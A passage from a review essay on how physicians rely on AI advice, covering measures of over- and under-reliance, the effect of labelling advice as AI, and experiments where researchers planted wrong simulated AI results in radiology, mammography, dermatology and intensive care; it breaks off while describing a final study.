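A physician who is unsure about a shadow may sensibly defer to an advisor who is usually right, even if the diagnosis later proves wrong. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each source is to be right, given that information.

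Guo and colleagues measure reliance by how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. People over-rely if they do this more often than an ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they do it less often. The measure's "reliance loss" is the performance lost by following advice too often or too rarely, and its "discrimination loss" is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

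For example, suppose a physician and an advisor disagree on 100 X-rays, and one of them is right each time. For half the X-rays, the diagnosis depends on the hidden areas of the chest, and the advisor is right 80% of the time. For the other half, the physician is right 70% of the time. The physician follows the advice on 70 X-rays, 40 in the first half and 30 in the second.

| How the physician chooses | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
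|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 45 |
| Always follows the advice | 55 |
| Follows it on exactly the 50 hidden-area X-rays (the ideal) | 75 |
| Follows it 70 times, including all 50 hidden-area X-rays | 67 |
| Follows it 70 times, including 40 hidden-area X-rays (what happened) | 57 |

The physician falls 18 diagnoses short of the ideal. Eight of these are reliance loss (75 − 67), because following the advice 70 times is too often. The other 10 are discrimination loss (67 − 57), because the physician followed it on the wrong X-rays in some of those 70 cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that the physician and advisor could gain by combining their answers, which is 20 diagnoses here (75 − 55), giving losses of 40% and 50%.

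Following advice too often and following it in the wrong cases call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same is true of physicians, a general warning that AI makes mistakes would help little, and they would need to know which X-rays the system tends to get wrong.

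Nobody can make this calculation for the 2021 experiment, because it requires the physicians' own answers. The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, but a physician who sees the advice may think of a third diagnosis. When every case is different, as with X-rays, researchers have to use limited data to estimate what the ideal decision-maker could have known, so they may set the standard too high.

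### What happens when physicians answer first

All these measures depend on knowing the physician's own answer, and asking for it can change what the physician does next, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI gave correct advice without explanations, people corrected only 30% of their errors. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people may have been less willing to take the AI's answer because they had already committed to their own.

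In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others gave provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers when the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful. Answering first did not take longer overall, although with so few radiologists the study could easily have missed a difference.

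Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Answering first brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. It seems to make people more reluctant to take advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

In a clinic where the program shows its diagnosis as soon as physicians open the image, relative self-reliance may therefore overstate how well they resist wrong advice, and relative AI reliance may understate how often they accept correct advice. Making them answer first would change the workflow the experiment was meant to study. Schemmer and colleagues add that a separate first answer may not always be possible or desirable in practice.

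People may also change an answer because they have looked at the case again. Chanda and colleagues say their design cannot separate this from the effect of the advice. Their published counts imply that physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, including six cases in which the language model had given the right answer, so following its advice cannot explain those six changes.

The alternative is to use other physicians or other cases to estimate what physicians would have done without advice, as the sepsis researchers did by withholding advice at random. This method does not affect the decisions physicians make with advice, but it cannot show which physicians changed their minds, so it cannot directly give either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. It would still have been enough to measure the average harm in the 2021 experiment. Gaube and colleagues could have asked another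 group to read the same eight X-rays without advice, and scored everyone's diagnoses.

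## Other experiments that gave physicians the same information under different labels

In 2023, Gaube and colleagues followed up the 2021 chest X-ray experiment using the same cases and the same two advisors, CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson, but this time all the advice was correct. Other researchers have compared AI with human or conventional sources of treatment recommendations, drug doses, test results and mammogram readings. The AI label made physicians more receptive in some studies and less receptive in others, partly because the studies compared AI with such different sources.

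### The same X-rays with only right advice

The follow-up had 223 participants, of whom 106 were radiologists and 117 were internal medicine and emergency physicians. Each saw one label throughout. The researchers also varied whether arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. Each physician had four cases with arrows and four without, chosen at random. The analysis included only six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to point at, and a technical fault left another without arrows.

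In a model covering both groups of physicians, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high under the AI label (p = 0.007). But in separate analyses of each group, the AI label's advantage was about 4 percentage points for the non-radiologists and 3 for the radiologists, and neither difference was significant (p = 0.129 and p = 0.155).

The two results are less inconsistent than they look. The model has a separate term for the combination of AI label and arrows, so the odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to X-rays without arrows. With arrows, the odds ratio is 2.10 × 0.57, or about 1.2. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for a newly qualified non-radiologist of average skill on a case of average difficulty.

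| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray without arrows | 85% | 92% |
| X-ray with arrows | 93% | 94% |

The comparisons within each group average over both rows and include only about half the physicians, so their estimates of the effect are smaller and less certain. The difference between the rows could be due to chance (p = 0.139). The AI label probably raised accuracy by a few points.

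Every proposed diagnosis was correct, so "accuracy" here again means agreement with the advice. A physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. Physicians agreed with CHEST-AI more often than with Dr. Johnson, so their decisions showed algorithm appreciation. They may have examined the X-rays more carefully under the AI label, or they may have deferred more, which would do harm whenever the advice was wrong. The study cannot show over-reliance because it included no wrong advice.

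Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal advisor, and because errors among only eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the advisor as incompetent. They still think their participants would have accepted wrong diagnoses, citing similar rates of agreement with correct advice in both experiments (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence because skilled and credulous physicians may both accept every correct diagnosis, so only their responses to wrong ones would distinguish them.

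The label had almost no effect on ratings of the advice. Non-radiologists rated it 0.04 points lower under the AI label and radiologists 0.02 points higher, on the same seven-point scale as before. The results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher.

Radiologists were, however, 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label. The published p-value, below 0.0001, seems to have been calculated as if each radiologist's several ratings came from different people. Correcting for this with the variances published for the whole sample gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which is still reasonable evidence. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI system to examine an image differently from a person, and so take its agreement as extra confirmation. If so, the AI label could make radiologists more confident even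 when they and the system had made the same mistake.

### Whether errors cost an AI advisor more than a human one

Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI in 2021, but not in the follow-up. To explain the difference, Gaube and colleagues suggest that the two wrong diagnoses each physician received in 2021 damaged the AI's reputation more than the human's, as in the original research on algorithm aversion. To test this, they compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only kind of advice included in both experiments.

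| Average rating (1 to 7) | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment, with two wrong diagnoses in eight | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Follow-up, with none | 5.28 | 5.26 |

The AI's rating was 0.32 points higher in the experiment without errors, while the human's was almost unchanged, as the explanation predicts. By a rough calculation from the published variances, chance would produce a difference this large between the two changes only about one time in 50.

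But the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to the two experiments, and physicians may have grown used to AI in the two years between them. The two samples did not differ in attitudes to AI or knowledge of it in any way that explained the change. However, the researchers measured knowledge with only one question and attitudes with three, so they could have missed a relevant difference.

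The explanation also holds only if physicians noticed the errors. Those who accepted both wrong diagnoses in 2021 had little reason to think less of CHEST-AI afterwards. If errors caused the lower ratings, the drop should appear mainly among physicians who rejected at least one wrong diagnosis, and only after they had seen that diagnosis. Because the cases came in random order, researchers could check both predictions with the 2021 data.

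In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents to read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. One group believed that AI had produced these and the other that the patient's own psychiatrist had, but the text was identical. Two of the summaries left out important details, and two of the recommendations went against clinical guidelines, such as one to reduce the dose of a medication that was working.

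Psychiatrists gave summaries labelled as AI an average of 3.07 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 for summaries under the psychiatrist's name, although the researchers had expected them to favour AI. The gap was similar for good and bad summaries. Right recommendations averaged 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the psychiatrist's name. Wrong ones averaged 1.75 and 1.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If psychiatrists acted on these ratings, the AI label would lead them to reject more good recommendations without protecting them from bad ones. This pattern is tentative because the gap for right recommendations was not significantly larger than the gap for wrong ones (p = 0.079).

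The lower ratings are consistent with people punishing AI for its errors. Ratings from the first visit alone would be a better test. Every participant saw that visit first, and its summary and recommendation were both correct, so there were no errors yet to punish. The published averages combine that visit with later ones, but Maslej and colleagues have made their data public.

Unlike Dr. Johnson, the human advisor in Maslej and colleagues' experiment was a treating psychiatrist who knew the patient. As the researchers acknowledge, participants might have preferred that psychiatrist's recommendation to any outsider's, human or machine. The researchers also collected only ratings, so it remains unknown whether the AI label would have changed treatment decisions.

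### Doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured prescribing decisions in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They showed 86 intensive care doctors the records of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 of 24 patients, some without advice and some with each of three kinds of additional information.

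In one condition, doctors saw a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In another, they saw a dose suggested by the AI Clinician, a real system trained on the records of about 17,000 patients. In the remaining condition, they saw the AI's suggested dose and the five patient characteristics that had influenced it most. The table shows how far prescriptions were, on average, from those that doctors gave the same patients without advice.

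| Additional information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. But they compared each condition only with the unaided one, and the shifts in dose with AI and peer information differ by 20 ml per hour, with standard deviations above 80. The shifts are also absolute distances, so they would exceed zero even if the information had no effect, because two groups of doctors will rarely prescribe the same average dose for a patient.

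More importantly, the peer and AI advice differed in both presentation and content. The doctors saw their peers' doses as a spread of values and the AI's as a single figure, and the doses were not the same. Experts had picked half of the patients partly for how the AI's suggestions compared with usual practice, and for nine of those 12 the AI departed from usual practice on at least one of the two drugs. A doctor has no reason to change her planned dose when she learns that most colleagues would give the same one, but an unusual suggestion leaves much more room for change. Nagendran and colleagues say that the two kinds of advice are not directly comparable, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of believing that advice comes from AI.

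The experiment includes an unaided baseline, which the chest X-ray experiments lack, and it shows that AI suggestions changed what doctors prescribed. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed it. Trainees later rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 2.16. As in 2021, doctors did not ignore AI even though their opinion of it was lukewarm. Experts don't agree on the right doses for sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether following the AI was a mistake.

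### An AI prediction and a urine test of equal accuracy

The largest label effect comes from *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), which surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians in late 2025. The physicians read six short descriptions of women who might have a bacterial urinary tract infection. For each, they estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result, labelled as coming from either AI or a paper test strip, and answered again.

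Huang and colleagues told 193 physicians that the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test that physicians use routinely. They told the other 179 that it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted what a laboratory culture would find. They gave both a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that each came out positive for 80% of patients with an infection, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that each came out negative for 60% of patients without one.

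These figures determine how far a physician's estimate should move. Suppose the physician first puts the chance of infection at 50%. Of 100 such patients, 50 have an infection and 50 don't. The test is positive for 40 of the infected patients (80% of 50) and 20 of the others (40% of 50), so 67% of patients with a positive result are infected (40 of 60). The test is negative for 10 infected patients and 30 others, so 25% of patients with a negative result are infected (10 of 40).

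The same calculation in terms of odds works for any starting estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of infection by the signal's likelihood ratio:

- for a positive result, 0.80 / (1 − 0.60) = 2
- for a negative result, (1 − 0.80) / 0.60 = 1/3

Starting odds of 1 (50%) rise to 2 (67%) after a positive result and fall to 1/3 (25%) after a negative one, so a negative result should change the physician's estimate more than a positive one.

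Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians gave each signal. The weight is an exponent on the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1. The table applies the estimated weights to a physician who starts at a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. Physicians gave a negative AI prediction a weight of 0.55, so this physician's odds would fall to (1/3)^0.55, or about 0.55, which is a probability of 35%.

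| | Weight on positive result | Estimate after positive result | Weight on negative result | Estimate after negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 67% | 1 | 25% |
| Dipstick | 1.07 | 68% | 1.12 | 23% |
| AI prediction | 0.87 | 65% | 0.55 | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick results almost exactly as they should have. They gave AI predictions less weight, slightly less when the result was positive and far less when it was negative. Across all cases, their estimates moved by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI prediction.

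Much of the reduction came from physicians who hardly used the AI. Of those given its results, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 6.7% of those given dipstick results. In their written comments, the physicians who hardly used the AI were more likely to express distrust of it or complain that they couldn't see how it worked. They didn't differ noticeably from the others in age or prescribing quality, but they tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations less.

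The physicians who used the AI gave its positive predictions at least as much weight as their colleagues gave a positive dipstick, but still underweighted its negative ones. This comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it leaves out a third of the physicians in the AI group and only a fifteenth of those in the dipstick group.

Huang and colleagues think physicians lacked a rule for interpreting the AI. Medical training teaches them that a negative result on a sensitive test is good evidence against a disease, and they apply this to the dipstick from habit. With the AI, they adjusted their judgments about equally after positive and negative predictions, as though both were equally informative. General doubt about the AI would have weakened their response to both kinds of prediction.

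Another possibility is that physicians were afraid to let an unfamiliar tool reassure them. Huang and colleagues reject this because such fear should have made physicians change their judgments less after a negative prediction than after a positive one, but the changes were equal. However, a negative prediction warranted a much larger change than a positive one, so caution could also explain the equal changes. The experiment does not clearly separate the two explanations.

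The effect on prescribing was smaller and less certain. After a negative result, physicians prescribed antibiotics in about 14% of cases with the dipstick and 18% with the AI (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer when they had intended to prescribe before seeing the result. They then dropped the prescription about 40% of the time after a negative dipstick and about 25% after a negative AI prediction (p = 0.037), though this comparison rests on only 210 decisions. After a positive result, the label made no significant difference.

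The two signals may not have been equivalent in one respect. Huang and colleagues told physicians that the AI tool used the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. Some of that history, such as diabetes, was also in the case description, so physicians may already have allowed for it in their first estimate. If so, part of the AI's prediction would not have been new to them, and they would have been right to give it less weight.

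A later stage of the experiment makes this unlikely as the main explanation. Physicians saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result that always agreed. Huang and colleagues told one group that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and the other that it had not. The first group should have moved about 7 points less, because the dipstick gave them little or no new information. The actual difference was 0.2 points. Since physicians ignored an overlap that every screen pointed out, they probably did not adjust for a subtler one.

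This second result also matters for wrong advice, because an AI tool that relies on a falsely positive dipstick is more likely to be wrong. A physician who treats the dipstick and the AI's advice as independent evidence will count the same error twice.

### Breast screening with the first reader hidden or disclosed

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* came close to testing directly whether physicians catch more errors when they know that an AI made them. Four radiologists checked first readings by an AI system or a colleague. All the first readings appeared as plain boxes around suspicious areas, so the format did not reveal the source. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the radiologists whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

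The second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The results section describes this as the effect of knowing the first reader's identity, whichever it was, and the statistical model has a single term for disclosure. The analysis therefore does not show whether the words "AI" and "radiologist" had different effects, although the abstract attributes the improvement to learning that the first reader was an AI.

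More corrections could mean that the radiologists rejected more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, seven times when they knew the source and six times when they did not. These counts don't suggest that disclosure made them dismiss more correctly marked cancers, but 13 readings are too few to rule that out.

Before starting, the radiologists had also received a summary of the AI system's accuracy and common failures, so they knew how reliable a finding labelled as AI was likely to be. The system raised more false alarms than the human first readers. Checking its findings more closely would therefore have been sensible, and need not reflect a prejudice against AI.

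### Why the label effects differ

| Experiment | What AI was compared with | Was the content the same? | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 chest X-ray experiment | An experienced radiologist | Yes, some of it wrong | Lower ratings from radiologists, no clear effect on decisions |
| Follow-up by Gaube and colleagues | An experienced radiologist | Yes, all of it right | No difference in ratings, somewhat more agreement |
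| Maslej and colleagues | The patient's psychiatrist | Yes, some of it wrong | Lower ratings, except for wrong recommendations |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Doses given by other doctors | No | Impossible to separate from the content |
| Huang and colleagues | A dipstick test | Same result and stated accuracy | Estimates moved 41% less |
| *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* | The same kind of reading with its source hidden | Yes, some of it wrong | More errors corrected, but perhaps not because of AI |

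The effect of an AI label depends on the label it is compared with as much as on the AI label itself. Physicians use the dipstick daily and treat its result as evidence about the patient. A colleague's view is an opinion, which people tend to discount. If physicians regard an AI prediction as another opinion, they will discount it relative to a dipstick but not necessarily relative to a radiologist's advice. That would reconcile the Danish results with those from the chest X-ray experiments. Huang and colleagues did not include a group who received the same prediction from a colleague, so nobody knows whether this explanation is true.

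In a registered field experiment, *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, physicians see patient profiles that differ only in whether they include a diagnosis suggested by AI, one suggested by a friend of a friend, or none. Because a friend of a friend is a much less impressive source than a radiologist, physicians might prefer the AI in this experiment and still prefer a radiologist to AI.

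Telling physicians that both sources are equally accurate removes one reason for treating them differently, but only if physicians believe it. Gaube and colleagues described both advisors as performing on a par with experts. Huang and colleagues gave exact figures and still found the largest effect. Before seeing those figures, the Danish physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, so the stated values roughly matched their experience, but they had only the researchers' word for the AI tool's accuracy. One physician commented, "I don't trust AI yet".

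The studies also differ in how finely they measured physicians' responses. In the table for the Danish experiment, the estimated probability of infection is 23% after a negative dipstick and 35% after a negative AI prediction. A physician who treats only when the probability is above 50% would withhold antibiotics in both cases, so an experimenter who recorded only the decision would find no label effect. With a threshold of 30%, the decision would change. The chest X-ray experiments recorded whether physicians accepted a diagnosis, not how likely they thought it was, so they could have missed a considerable difference in belief. Such a difference matters to a patient only if it changes what the physician does, which it may do in other cases or when the stakes are higher.

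Errors may also affect how physicians respond to the AI label. The label did best in the follow-up, where CHEST-AI was never wrong, and worse in the two experiments with wrong advice and ratings. The Danish physicians may also have seen what looked like errors. Huang and colleagues chose both the AI tool's and the dipstick's results at random, regardless of symptoms, so a woman in severe pain was as likely to get a negative result as one with mild discomfort. Physicians may excuse an odd result from a familiar test like the dipstick but trust a new AI tool less after one. If so, the gap between the AI tool and the dipstick should be smaller in the first case each physician saw, before odd results had accumulated.

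## Simulated AI advice with no human-labelled comparison

In many experiments with simulated AI, physicians never see the same advice labelled as human. The researchers compare physicians' decisions after wrong advice with their decisions after right advice or no advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice shows how much harm the wrong advice does, but not how much of that harm is due to the AI label.

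### Ninety X-rays, read four times

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists at one American hospital to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. Half the X-rays showed a lung cancer confirmed by biopsy, and half came from patients whose CT scans showed no nodule or mass. For each X-ray, the radiologists answered yes or no to whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. A radiologist who rejected a wrong simulated AI result was therefore automatically right, unlike in the 2021 experiment.

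In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In each of the other three, the researchers said they were testing a different AI program, but none of these programs existed. Michael Atalay, a thoracic radiologist on the team, had chosen a result of "normal" or "abnormal" for every X-ray, and the results stayed the same in all three sessions. Each result appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud.

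Atalay's results were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12. Four X-rays with cancer were marked "normal", and eight without cancer were marked "abnormal". The researchers told the radiologists that each program scored above 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The invented results did score above 0.85. Their score was 0.87, the average of the share of X-rays with cancer correctly marked "abnormal" (41 of 45) and the share without cancer correctly marked "normal" (37 of 45).

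The three AI sessions differed in what else the radiologists saw or heard. In one, the researchers said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said that it would not. In the last session, the result again stayed in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed, when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | False alarms, when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
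|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did a great deal of harm on X-rays both with and without cancer. When the file kept the AI result and there was no box, radiologists gave up about 31% of the right answers they would otherwise have given on the four cancers (30.3 of 97.3 points) and about 71% on the eight X-rays without cancer (34.6 of 48.6 points). These percentages assume that wrong results never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

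The radiologists may have accepted "abnormal" more readily because an unnecessary scan is a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. The eight X-rays were also harder, and radiologists are easier to persuade when they are undecided. Even without AI, they wanted a scan about half the time, perhaps partly because the researchers had told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75.

A general decline in the radiologists' performance over the 16 months of the experiment is unlikely to explain the main result, even though the session without AI always came first. The changes in their accuracy closely followed the AI results. In the later sessions, they became more accurate on X-rays with correct AI results, but missed more cancers where the AI result was "normal" and raised more false alarms where it was "abnormal".

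Bernstein and colleagues assigned the wrong results to X-rays that radiologists were more likely to read correctly. They argue that this made the harm look smaller than it would be in practice, because radiologists who are likely to read an X-ray correctly are harder to mislead. But it could also have made the harm look larger, because wrong advice can only do harm when the radiologist would otherwise have been right, and that is most often the case with cancers that almost everyone finds.

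### The record, the box and the reader who had doubts

Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they thought the AI result would be deleted (p = 0.03), and they may also have missed fewer cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI result when the disagreement will be recorded, because agreeing looks safer if a patient later sues. Radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box than without it (p = 0.04). The paper's summary also says the box reduced false alarms, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

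The sample is too small to support either remedy. The analysis covered five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers rests on 20 decisions and each figure for false alarms on 40. Deleting the result therefore prevented about two false alarms, and the box prevented two or three missed cancers. In a simple paired test, a difference would be significant only if at least six decisions changed, all in the same direction. The published p-values come from a more complex model, which may understate the uncertainty with so few radiologists. The main effect of wrong results is much larger, especially on false alarms, where it amounts to 12 to 14 decisions out of 40.

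The apparent benefit of the box is also puzzling. A box appeared only when the AI result was "abnormal", so the four cancers with a result of "normal" never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving radiologists more attention for these four. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time, so practice or memory could have helped them just as much.

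After the last session, the researchers explained the deception. One of the six radiologists had not fully believed the cover story and had guessed that the experimenter might be studying the radiologists' own behaviour. This radiologist also hadn't noticed whether the AI results would be kept or deleted. The researchers excluded the radiologist from the analysis, which makes sense if the aim is to learn how people respond when they believe that advice comes from AI. However, the results don't describe sceptical radiologists, who also work in hospitals.

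The readers were also close colleagues of the researchers who deceived them, and the initials of all six match those of co-authors on the paper. To encourage effort, the researchers told them that Atalay, a vice chair of research, would help compare their performance, but no comparison took place. This may have made them read more carefully than participants in an anonymous online study, and perhaps more cautious about missing a cancer.

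### Mammograms with the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they called a "purported" AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

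The experimenters planned these suggestions, including the errors, rather than taking them from a real AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the system as simulated and notes that the radiologists believed it was a newly developed product. Screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an account by RSNA, the society whose journal published the study, show the program loading a mammogram, appearing to evaluate it and displaying a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks suspicious areas.

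The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
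| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody read the mammograms without AI, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

Inexperienced radiologists also rejected a lot of correct advice. If the figures in the table apply to the final 40 mammograms, these radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly, but would have scored 70% by copying the AI every time. Only the very experienced radiologists, at about 71%, did as well as the AI. The others made many errors by following wrong suggestions and many by rejecting correct ones.

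Inexperienced radiologists had good reason to defer to the AI. On ten-point scales, their median rating was nine for its accuracy and two for their own skill. By the eleventh suggestion, they had also seen ten sound ones.

### Explanations and warnings

Several of the same researchers tested two possible remedies. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) told 92 radiologists that a real AI would support them as they rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. The researchers had actually set the suggestions themselves and made eight of the 30 wrong. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps that supposedly explained the suggestions.

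Radiologists gave the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not differ significantly whether they had no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap with a chart of the features behind the suggestion. It also made no significant difference whether they had first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, both or neither.

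These results don't rule out a benefit from explanations and warnings. The 92 radiologists were spread over seven groups of about 13, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The radiologists looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little chance of helping. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heatmaps cut biased decisions by junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%, but that experiment had only six radiologists.

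The suggestions in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button. In the 16% of cases where radiologists didn't click, they gave the right category 61% of the time. This figure may overstate how accurate they would have been without AI across all cases, because they chose when to do without it, and when they did so and were right, the breast was usually either clearly normal or clearly abnormal. Everyone also received wrong suggestions for the same eight breasts, so part of the gap between 78% and 28% could come from those images being harder.

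### General practitioners and skin lesions

A physician's own first answer can also serve as a baseline. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, asked 50 British general practitioners to diagnose ten skin lesions from pictures and patient details. The doctors then saw an AI diagnosis for each lesion and could change their answers. Eight of the AI diagnoses were right. Of the other two, one called a benign lesion malignant and the other called a malignant lesion benign.

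On these two lesions, correct diagnoses fell from 46% before the advice to 22% after it, so the general practitioners gave up at least half of their correct diagnoses. Correct decisions about what to do with the patient, such as making an urgent referral, fell from 54% to 25%. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who also answered before seeing the advice, gave up only about one in seven of their correct diagnoses. The general practitioners had less expertise to draw on, since most had under five years' experience and 70% had not used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining skin, in the past year.

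With correct advice, their share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on the five everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on three harder ones. Only two lesions came with wrong advice, so the size of the harm depends heavily on which two the researchers chose.

The doctors also knew they were taking part in a simulation with no real AI, but the researchers told them only afterwards that some of the diagnoses were wrong. The doctors may have played along by changing their answers as they thought a user of such a system would. But they may also have treated the diagnoses as useful information regardless of their source, which would mean that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they don't believe it came from an AI.

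### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The experiments described so far took place at a screen. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The ward had a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their prescriptions.

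The research team invented all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because their doses were extreme, such as a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The 83% figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

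These physicians did much better than the radiologists in the mammography experiments, but the tasks were very different. An extreme dose is easier to spot than a BI-RADS category that is one step too high, and Festor and colleagues warn that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the figure. The physicians had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. Asking them whether to stop a recommendation also encouraged them to look for reasons to do so, which may partly explain why they stopped more than a quarter of the safe ones too.

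In one of each physician's unsafe cases, the nurse used a script to try up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. This tested the effect of adding human persuasion to the AI's advice, so it does not compare that advice with the same advice from a human.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of these physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704. There was no clear increase in how often they looked at the explanations beside it, although 19 physicians are too few to rule one out. According to Festor and colleagues, they also did not go back to the chart, monitor or patient more often to check what was wrong. The physicians seem to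 have noticed the unsafe doses by comparing them with their own.

### When the evidence contradicts the AI

A physician who uses an AI system for months could learn from patients' outcomes that it is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

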